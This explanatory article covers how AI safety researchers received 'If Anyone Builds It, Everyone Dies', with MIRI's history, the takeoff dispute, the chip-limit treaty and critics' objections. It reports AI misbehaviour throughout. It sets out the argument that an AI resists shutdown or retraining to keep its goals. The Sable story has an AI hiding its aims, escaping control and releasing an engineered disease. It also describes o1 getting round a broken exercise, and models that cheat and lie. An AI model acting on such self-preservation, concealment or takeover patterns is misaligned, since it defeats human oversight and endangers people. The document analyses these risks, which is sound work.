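# How AI safety researchers received "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

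## MIRI and the AI safety field before the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Little, Brown published it on September 16, 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's techniques would kill every human being, and they ask governments to stop its development by treaty. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who had spent years worrying about AI, several of whom knew both men well. Their objections are easier to understand given what they already agreed on with MIRI and what they had argued with it about for years.

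### The basic worry

Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. It did not exist when the book came out. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares fear later systems that would plan and invent far better than any person who has ever lived, not any current system.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. It is a problem because developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it. The score depends only on the behaviour. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject that MIRI reposted a month before the book came out, divides the task in two. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe to give a very capable system. Inner alignment is getting any chosen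 goal into the system. MIRI thinks the inner problem is more basic, since the choice of goal matters only if developers can instil it.

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes, whether or not all humans die. The usual argument for expecting one is that a system can reach almost any long-range goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unaltered and has plenty of resources, which makes people who might shut it down or retrain it obstacles. The argument doesn't assume that the system feels malice or fear. Someone can think a takeover quite likely and still doubt that it would kill everyone.

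### From building superintelligence to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. MIRI (2024) recalls in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into the matter, decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 turned the institute towards what he then called "Friendly AI" and researchers now call alignment.

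From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI's staff mostly built communities, including one around LessWrong, the rationality forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009 and where much of the later dispute took place. From 2013 they worked on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an idealised reasoner should make decisions, and in 2017 they began a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

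One LessWrong commenter on MIRI's update did not consider this failure much evidence that alignment is out of reach. The commenter guessed that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original lines of attack on the problem, and that many of them shared the same starting assumptions. MIRI's leaders drew a much darker conclusion, which Yudkowsky published on April 1, 2022 in a post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus quotes the post's opening statement that humanity obviously "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

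The content of the post was serious, and Yudkowsky did not advise giving up, though the date made it look like a joke and he left that question open in its last lines. He proposed to measure "dignity" in the log odds of human survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does going from a third to a half. On this scale, work is worth doing even when the chance of survival stays close to zero. Yudkowsky used the idea to argue against panicking, lying to keep up morale, and betting everything on a clever scheme because "otherwise we're doomed anyway". He also wrote that persuading one or two careful companies would help little, since a less careful one would build the same thing perhaps a year later.

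In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that the log odds of survival were the right thing to maximise. He still rejected the "die with dignity" mindset, which he found depressing and unlikely to help anyone improve those odds. (In card games, an "out" is a card that would still win the hand.) Most people who worked full time on alignment would have rejected the first premise, since their estimates of the probability of doom were far below Yudkowsky's.

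A year later Yudkowsky took his case to the general public. In March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Yudkowsky replied in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that six months would achieve almost nothing. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy by airstrike any cluster built by a country outside the agreement, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to keep the ban in force.

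Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most-visited page for a week, and a reporter brought up the subject at a White House briefing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a member had posted long extracts, readers were divided. Defenders said he was only describing, with unusual frankness, how states would treat AI if they thought it was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. One critic wrote that the plan makes sense for somebody who puts the chance of doom above 99% but is insane for somebody who puts it below 20%, as the critic believed most experts did. Much of the argument over the book's treaty follows similar lines, because people who agree that AI could kill everyone can still disagree widely about what is worth risking to prevent it.

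MIRI's leaders had long thought a technical solution unlikely, but still more likely than a global halt. In 2023 they reversed that ranking. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected, and these leaders concluded that less time was left. MIRI was also encouraged that the public and officials were taking the danger more seriously than its leaders had predicted. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI now had less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope of an agreement between governments, so it made public communication and policy its first priority.

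In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, written by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and stay inside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public consider open to serious discussion. She declined, writing, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." She wrote that plenty of other groups were already taking the pragmatic route, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version. The plan already included a short book for general readers with a detailed online supplement. MIRI had therefore chosen and defended the bluntness that reviewers complained about in 2025 more than a year before they did so.

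Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a footnote to the MIRI update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still the institute's strength, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and decision makers inside AI companies would do more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. One commenter worried that if MIRI based its whole case on alignment being hard, and the next few years brought real or apparent progress, people might stop listening to its other warnings too. MIRI went ahead with the shift. Later in 2024, a member of its communications team answered a question from Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum by saying that MIRI had new technical governance and communications teams, was doing some work in Washington, and was doing much less alignment research than before. At the end of that year, MIRI had enough money for about two more years (MIRI, 2024).

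### The field around MIRI

By the time the book came out, MIRI was a small part of a field it had helped to start. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on the book from outside that field, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that AI safety has no single text to argue with, though it does have a central figure in Yudkowsky. Their description of Yudkowsky is about half right, since nearly everyone in the field had read him, but most of them worked outside MIRI on plans he thought hopeless.

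In September 2025, Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was a research fellow there, and Soares was its president. Their colleagues Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, and Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, did much of the responding on their behalf.

The largest AI companies had their own safety teams. Neel Nanda led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tried to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, developed methods for getting useful work out of AI systems that might be plotting against their users. Buck Shlegeris ran it and Ryan Greenblatt was its chief scientist. Shlegeris had once worked at MIRI, and the two organisations had been on friendly terms. MIRI had helped set up Redwood's office space and sent it job applicants. "Lab-adjacent" here means people who work inside the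 companies or on methods meant for the companies to adopt.

Others worked on laws, institutions and international agreements. Several of these groups had roots in the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. A newer group was the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that the forecaster Peter Wildeford helped found.

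Much of the field's money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats. The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had also given MIRI a $7.7 million grant in 2020. By 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Clara Collier edited *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the movement. Kelsey Piper, who had written about AI risk at Vox for years, had just joined a new magazine, *The Argument*. Oliver Habryka led Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that ran LessWrong, and Raymond Arnold worked there.

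Nearly all of these people thought that AI takeover was a serious risk, and none of them thought existing methods were good enough. In June 2024 Nanda called it "absolutely ridiculous" to infer from progress in interpretability that researchers had the problem under control, and MIRI quoted the remark. They differed partly in how large they thought the risk was. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction, without an aggressive response from governments, at more than 90%, while Geoffrey Hinton, the most prominent scientist to warn of the danger, had at different times given figures of 10% within twenty years and more than 50%.

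They also disagreed about the value of current research. MIRI's leaders thought most of the field was studying irrelevant questions or assuming that the hardest part of the problem was already solved. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than some of their own staff. They thought humans at their current level of ability should not attempt alignment at all and should first find ways to make people smarter. Lab-adjacent researchers thought they could learn something about future models by experimenting on current ones. Many of them also hoped that AI systems would eventually do much of the work, an idea known as automated alignment research.

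That affected how they dealt with the companies. A safety method protects nobody unless developers adopt it, so people working on one have a reason to stay on good terms with them. A campaign to have governments shut down the developers' main business doesn't need their goodwill and will probably destroy it. One reader of the TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum had already described these approaches as rival strategies and noted that Yudkowsky was pushing the second.

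### The argument over takeoff

An older disagreement about how fast AI would improve lay behind much of this. Yudkowsky had long expected a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI below or near human level to AI far above it. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training of language models from human feedback at OpenAI, was the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff would be gradual, which he had set out in a 2018 essay. On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage in a chat channel before the two discussed it (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

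Christiano had stated his view as a testable prediction. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, and everyone would notice the difference. He reasoned that slightly worse AI would come before incredibly capable AI and would already be extremely valuable. If someone could raise a given sum to train a system that could take over the world, someone else would have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less powerful system that transformed the world, and would have profited from it.

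Humans are the obvious counterexample to steady progress, because chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have had none of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution had not optimized chimpanzees for usefulness. He expected AI's usefulness to rise more or less steadily because developers would optimize for it throughout.

Yudkowsky thought the step from "there will be a precursor" to "the precursor will have had a large effect" was invalid. He noted that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 others but keeps growing if each produces 1.001, and AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold. Strategy could create another threshold, because an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one able to hide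 everything could strike. The operators might therefore see no trouble until the last step. Evolution had also got from something like chimpanzees to humans with relatively few genetic changes, from which he concluded that AI developers could stumble on large leaps in ability. He forecast that the economy would grow at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

The examples weaken Christiano's inference, but they do not show that AI will jump, and Yudkowsky was careful to say that he was describing possibilities the evidence had not ruled out. Economic growth was a poor way to test which of them was right. Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow institutions would keep even very capable AI from noticeably raising measured output. If so, growth could look steady for years whether or not AI was advancing smoothly. At one point he conceded that the four-year doubling might happen, but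 said that everyone would still die.

Christiano expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a world already in upheaval, where people were alarmed and researchers could learn from somewhat weaker systems. Safety methods could then improve along with the models. Yudkowsky expected people to misread the early signs. Operators would see a weak AI avoiding things they disliked and congratulate themselves on how well it behaved. He thought even a visible shock might not help much. As an example, he noted that well into the Covid pandemic, governments were still letting regulators take their time and were not rushing to build more vaccine factories.

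## What the book argued and the treaty it asked for

The short book that MIRI had planned in 2024 came out at 256 pages. In the first part Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, in the second they tell a story in which it does, and in the third they discuss how to prevent it. Much of the detail is on a companion website, including answers to objections and a draft treaty.

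### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting events and steering them towards a chosen outcome. Humans can do both in nearly any field. AIs were still less general than people when the book came out, but Yudkowsky and Soares saw no reason to expect that to last.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train an AI rather than write it. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which are random at first. The training program shows the model some text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual one, calculates how a small change in each weight would have improved the guess, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After enough repetitions the model can hold a conversation, but its makers can't tell from the weights why it says what it does. Such a system is described in the book as "grown, not crafted", and *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the website,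 discusses how it differs from handcrafted software. When a chatbot threatened a New York Times reporter, its developers had no faulty line of code to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the weights to DNA. A geneticist with a person's full genome can tell their eye colour but can't predict what they will do next week.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model that learns to succeed at hard tasks will come to want things. They use "want" only to describe behaviour. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does. In one of their examples, a security exercise required OpenAI's o1 model to retrieve a secret from a server that, by mistake, was not running. The model found a way to start the server and get the secret directly. They argue that training that rewards success also rewards this kind of persistence.

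Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that developers don't get the wants they train for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to like sex and sweet, fatty food. Those tastes led our ancestors to have more surviving children, but people today eat ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, training an AI to do one thing gives it a set of drives that together produce that result under training conditions. When conditions change, the drives remain but may no longer produce the intended result. This is a failure of inner alignment, and it is in addition to any mistake in choosing the target. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence made this way would share human values.

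Current systems provide some evidence for this step. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the fullest version of the treaty proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team point out that users can still get past frontier models' safeguards fairly easily with prompts, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These failures show that training often doesn't produce the behavior developers intend, but not how far a much more capable system would depart from it. For that, the book relies mostly on the comparison with evolution.

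The book makes the usual argument for AI takeover, that almost any goal the AI ends up with gives it a reason to gain power. It adds that human extinction would follow as a side effect. A superintelligence with strange preferences would keep people around only if they happened to be the best means to something it wanted, which would be a remarkable coincidence. People would also get in the way, because they might launch nuclear weapons or build a second superintelligence, and keeping the planet cool enough for them would limit how much energy the AI could generate.

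Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would lose the conflict, and they return to the example of Stockfish. A strong amateur can be quite sure that he'll lose to the program, but he can't say which move will beat him, since he would have to play as well as the program to know. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on any particular weapon or plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers might solve these problems by trial and error if they could survive the errors. Developers can test an AI while it is too weak to take over, but their methods will be untested on the first one that is strong enough, and nobody will be able to correct a failure then. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can check on the ground but can't reach afterwards. It also discusses Chernobyl, where the reaction was fast and self-amplifying and the safety margin was narrow, and computer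 security, where attackers search for the rare cases in which a defence fails.

The argument depends heavily on this last step, because a model with the wrong goals is a manageable problem as long as its makers can retrain it. The more the first dangerous system differs from the last harmless one, the less developers can learn from earlier tests. How large that difference will be is part of the old dispute about takeoff.

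Yudkowsky and Soares review the AI companies' plans and compare the people behind them to alchemists hoping to turn lead into gold. They think Elon Musk's plan for an AI that values truth would kill everyone even if someone knew how to carry it out. OpenAI had hoped to have AI solve the alignment of superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI good enough for that job would already be dangerous. They consider interpretability research useful but not a plan. They also don't expect warnings to be enough, and give the example of companies that kept putting lead in petrol long after there were clear signs of harm because nobody had definitive proof.

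### The story of Sable

The middle of the book follows an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide describes it as an advanced reasoning model that a company named Galvanic trains in the near future. Sable thinks in a form its makers can't read, and many copies of it can work together as one. It develops its own aims, hides them and escapes the company's control. It then gathers money, computers and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent only after humans have lost effective control, and then uses up the Earth.

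Yudkowsky and Soares present this story as one path among many. At several points Sable tries different tactics, one works, and the authors say it doesn't matter which. They also give Sable difficulties that they doubt a real AI would face, so that readers can't attribute its victory to luck. The story does assume that one AI gets well ahead of the others and that nobody notices in time to organise a response.

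### Two forms of the thesis

The book's central claim has a short form and a longer, qualified one. The longer one is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

The book's title is the short form of its thesis, and similar wording appears on the website. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they would set the limit on computer chips very low because "Erring too high means everyone dies." In the preamble to their draft treaty, governments declare alarm that developing superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Neither sentence limits the claim to particular AI techniques. Read as a forecast of the path we are on, the short form is the thesis without qualification.

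The qualified thesis implies the unqualified one only if methods and understanding are still much like today's when someone builds superintelligence. Suppose a reader gives the qualified thesis a 95% chance of being true, gives even odds that methods will have improved greatly by then, and puts the risk at 10% if they have. For this reader, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 53%, which is far from the certainty of the book's title. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the even odds because they think alignment research is at the stage of alchemy and companies are moving much faster than it is. Some critics who shared their worry but not their certainty disputed the premise that methods and understanding will still be much like today's.

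The treaty fits the qualified thesis better, because Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop development until people know enough to do it safely, which they expect to take decades. If superintelligence were fatal whatever its builders knew, governments would need a permanent ban.

### The eight-chip line

In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky asked for a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train AI, but he didn't give a figure. The book sets a threshold of eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. Anyone holding more would have to let international inspectors monitor how they use them. Larger clusters could keep running under supervision, though people sometimes misread the proposal as a ban on owning more than eight chips.

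The standard chip in these discussions is NVIDIA's H100. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares put its price at about $30,000, so eight cost about $240,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in AI. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic owner might use 40% of that capacity. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives

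8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²³ FLOP a year.

In mid-2025, training one of the most powerful models took more than 100,000 chips running for months. At the same 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. Someone with eight H100s would need around 3,000 years to do as much. Even training DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take eight H100s about 30 years.

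The limit is so far below anything that looked dangerous in 2025 that it needs a defence. Yudkowsky and Soares give one in their reply to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They concede that something would be lost, but argue that a limit set too low would hamper interesting projects for a few people with more than a quarter of a million dollars' worth of chips, while one set too high would kill everyone. Nobody knows where the danger begins, and they think it would be foolish to try to find the exact point. Their argument is reasonable if there is a real chance that fairly small clusters will become dangerous, and how soon that might happen depends on algorithms.

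Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 3,000-fold gap would close in a little over seven years, after which eight H100s could reproduce a 2025 frontier model in a year. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving on its own, or about two years' normal progress. A limit that is far too cautious at first might therefore be about right within a decade if researchers keep improving the algorithms.

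*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, sets the limit at sixteen H100s, compared with eight in the book. A footnote there describes the book's figure as a clearly safe limit and twice that number as "likely still safe for some time yet", so eight was not an estimate of what is dangerous.

### What states would have to do

The book proposes an international shutdown treaty. States would gather their AI chips into data centres that they declare to inspectors, and they would track or stop the production of new chips. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is feasible for large clusters because they use so much electricity. One chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with several hundred thousand chips needs as much as a small city, and satellites can see both the building and its transmission lines. A state could try to hide a data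 centre inside a mountain. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the generators at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, the American military bunker in Colorado, could power around 10,000 advanced chips, but that running them continuously would take about a tank truck of diesel every day, or twenty trucks a day for 200,000 chips.

New chips are even easier to control. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them. The authors expect that a country would need more than ten years to copy this supply chain.

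Little of this reasoning applies to small clusters. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, which satellites won't find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate clusters of 10,000 chips without much trouble, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding them may become quite difficult below 100.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would make any limit on chips obsolete. Governments would make it illegal to publish or carry out work that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to push the algorithms forward, and that most of them wouldn't break the law. They accept that some would, but expect people working in secret, without funding or colleagues, to make slower progress. Their precedent for restraint is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists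 agreed to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

If a state or company outside the treaty began building a large unmonitored data centre, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they would sabotage it or destroy it from the air. Yudkowsky had already proposed such strikes in TIME. In the book they are part of a treaty that states would announce in advance, so that nobody builds such a data centre because they misjudged how others would respond.

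Much would stay legal under the treaty. People could keep using existing chatbots on monitored chips, and the authors would probably allow specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Most owners of home computers would notice no change. The treaty would prevent the development of the next generation of general-purpose models, along with any benefits they might have brought.

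Yudkowsky and Soares also say that governments that aren't ready for a halt could take steps to keep a later one possible, starting with international tracking of AI chips. They don't recommend settling for this, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not get clearer before it is too late. MIRI's governance team has worked on the option anyway. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the capacities a government would need, including shipping records from chip makers, chips that can report their location, registered data centres and regular inspections.

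The fallback involves much of the same equipment as the treaty but leaves out the decision to stop. It also gets weaker with time. More chips go into circulation every year, and better algorithms make small clusters more useful. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a government also has to worry about how people run existing models, which takes far less hardware than training new ones.

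### MIRI's draft of November 2025

Before the book came out, Aaron Scher of MIRI presented the text of a treaty in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and mentioned a forthcoming paper. Scher and colleagues published the paper in November 2025, so the people who reviewed the book in September could not have read it. The closest text available to them was the tentative draft on the website, which has the same compute thresholds and sixteen-chip cutoff as the paper but quite different institutions.

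The paper opens with the qualified thesis, but its case for a treaty requires only a much weaker claim. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they argue that governments should not accept even that risk. A reader who finds the book far too certain could still support the treaty.

Its limits apply to the total computation in a training run. The last column of the table shows how long eight H100s would need to do that much computation, under the assumptions above.

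| Training run | Rule | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 36 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only | 36 days to 10 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 10 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than a year |

Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the upper limit in mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it by a factor of three. People could keep running those models but could retrain them only slightly. The international body could grant exceptions for activities such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars.

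Scher and colleagues set the monitoring threshold at sixteen chips partly because a cluster of that size is too slow to break the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach it with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The threshold protects less well against retraining existing models, because sixteen unmonitored chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks on the same assumptions.

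Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the size threshold, move it into a declared facility and submit a register, which it would then update every 90 days. The deadline looks too ambitious for small clusters. In an appendix on how the search might go, Scher and colleagues expect states to register clusters of 100 chips by about day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

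Inspectors would stay at the declared sites with cameras and instruments for measuring power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to check that the results match. One of the simpler safeguards is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would still let them run a finished model but would make it difficult to train a new one, because training requires much faster connections. The draft also includes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs did not clearly advance AI research enough for their everyday use to need the same scrutiny. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved.

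In the website's version, a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would run the treaty and decide most matters by majority. Scher and colleagues replaced it with an executive council that starts with the United States and China and acts only by consensus. This better reflects which countries have the chips, and it probably makes the agreement easier for both to sign. It also weakens the surprise inspections, which a majority could order in the earlier draft, because either country could now veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies to catch the other cheating. The new draft allows for this by having both countries run independent verification programmes with full access to the inspectors' data.

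The research rules became narrower too. The tentative draft restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later text restricts only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification, though chip design stays on the restricted list.

The article on enforcement allows a member to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to treat a strike that follows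 these rules as an act of aggression. Countries outside the agreement could also be targets, though they have not made that promise.

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist, and sketch a slower route that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration and exchanges of information. They also list the drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and some risk that governments will abuse their new powers.

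A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, a formula that appears in other arms control treaties. During those twelve months it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms go further than any precedent Scher and colleagues could readily find. They cite North Korea as a warning, since it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its programme despite the sanctions that followed.

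## Critics who shared the worry but not the certainty

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research listened to the audiobook in September 2025 and posted a review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, on LessWrong the same day. He called the first two parts the best explanation for general readers of why powerful AI might be misaligned, and knew of nothing else half as good. He thought the third part, on what to do about it, was somewhere between okay and awful, and said he might tell people to skip it. He still recommended the book, but rejected its thesis and its proposed limits on chips.

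He objected to the third part partly because Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss automated alignment research without answering the most careful versions of the idea. He admitted that hardly anyone had published those versions, and that his colleague Ryan Greenblatt was still writing one up. A commenter thought it was too much to expect Yudkowsky and Soares to answer them.

Shlegeris disagreed most with the book's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares often state a qualified version, which assumes methods like today's, and he had a good deal of sympathy for it. But they also often state or imply the unqualified version in the title, and he accused them of sliding from one to the other.

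### From the qualified thesis to the title

Getting from the qualified thesis to the title takes at least one more premise. Shlegeris sets out two arguments that would do it. In the simpler one, superintelligence arrives before much has changed:

1. If someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Someone will in fact build it in a world very like today's.
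3. Therefore everyone will die.

This could be right if superintelligence comes very soon, or if weaker AI has little effect on the world beforehand. Shlegeris used to make this argument himself, and when he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares he took it to be theirs. He gave it up as he changed his mind about fast takeoff. He doubts that they are making it in the book, because they take no position on when superintelligence will arrive and don't want to claim that weaker AI will be unimportant. He thinks they are relying on a longer argument:

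1. If someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. The world may be very different by then. Superintelligence may be decades away, fairly powerful AI may have been around for some time, and researchers may have much more practice at getting AIs to do what they want.
3. None of these differences changes the outcome.
4. Therefore everyone will die.

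Once Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the world may change, what would happen in a world like today's no longer settles what will happen. Their argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that the differences don't matter. The reader in the earlier example arrived at an overall risk of about 53% by assuming that much better methods would cut the danger to 10%. If better methods make no difference, both the 10% and the overall risk become 95%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about today's techniques.

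Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book about this claim or about how the world might change before superintelligence is built. He imagines that the people who build it will already have much stronger AI than today's and will often have seen it do unintended things with bad consequences. He thinks the years until then offer many chances to reduce the risk and that most of the effort should go into using them. He would have backed a weaker thesis that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that every reason for hope has flaws, and that developers should have to show that the chance of extinction is extremely low, which they are not on course to do. He later decided that the book's overstatement was a bigger problem than he had first thought.

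One commenter replied that the conditions on the thesis are plain from the first chapter and make little practical difference. The commenter argued that if nobody can stop companies from building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible, the world won't have changed enough by then to save anyone. That is the simpler argument again, and it depends on a view about timing that the book doesn't defend. Another commenter made the better point that change could also make things worse. Years of profitable AI would build economic momentum, making it harder to stop when the systems became really dangerous. So Shlegeris needs to show that at least some of the changes he expects would help.

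### Doubts about the qualified thesis

Other critics also doubted the starting premise. William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. He thought it was fine for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, or for showing that a system may not do what it was trained for when conditions change.

Developers can put a model in thousands of strange situations, see what it does and train it again, whereas nothing in evolution tested early humans with birth control and ice cream and then adjusted their brains until they passed. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers get only one try with an AI strong enough to take over. That is a serious answer, but it is separate from the comparison with evolution, which shows that training can produce unintended goals but not that developers will fail to find and correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz,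 a blogger who had reviewed the book very favourably, was less impressed with MacAskill's point, and wrote in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the book and many earlier writers had already answered it.

MacAskill also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had conflated different kinds of misalignment. A commenter on Shlegeris's review summarised him as saying that there is plenty of evidence that AIs fail to do what users want, but not much that they will try to take over. Mowshowitz understood MacAskill to be suggesting that an AI with the wrong goals might still dislike risk and accept something like a salary rather than gamble on seizing power.

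Whether a salary would deter an AI from attempting a takeover depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to succeed. Suppose it values the salary at 90% of what it would get from controlling everything, and a failed takeover leaves it with nothing. It should then attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 90%. An AI barely capable of taking over might not be that confident, but a superintelligence probably would be. The idea therefore offers little protection against the systems the book is about, and more against weaker ones that people might want to employ as researchers. Mowshowitz thought it was badly confused, since the book's thesis is that imperfect alignment becomes catastrophic once an AI is superhuman.

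MacAskill did not think the future was safe. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said that the book was not arguing for a "10% chance of ruin" and that he was not arguing against one. He also said he expected people to mess up the future even if alignment went fine.

Neel Nanda objected mainly to the book's level of confidence. He had not finished it, but he understood it to claim that building superintelligence on the current path would kill everyone with a probability above 98%, a figure he supplied himself. He thought that much confidence was incredibly hard to defend about something so complex and poorly understood. A probability above 20% seemed highly defensible to him, and enough to support many of the book's conclusions. He worried that thoughtful readers would see how weak the case for near certainty was and ignore the rest.

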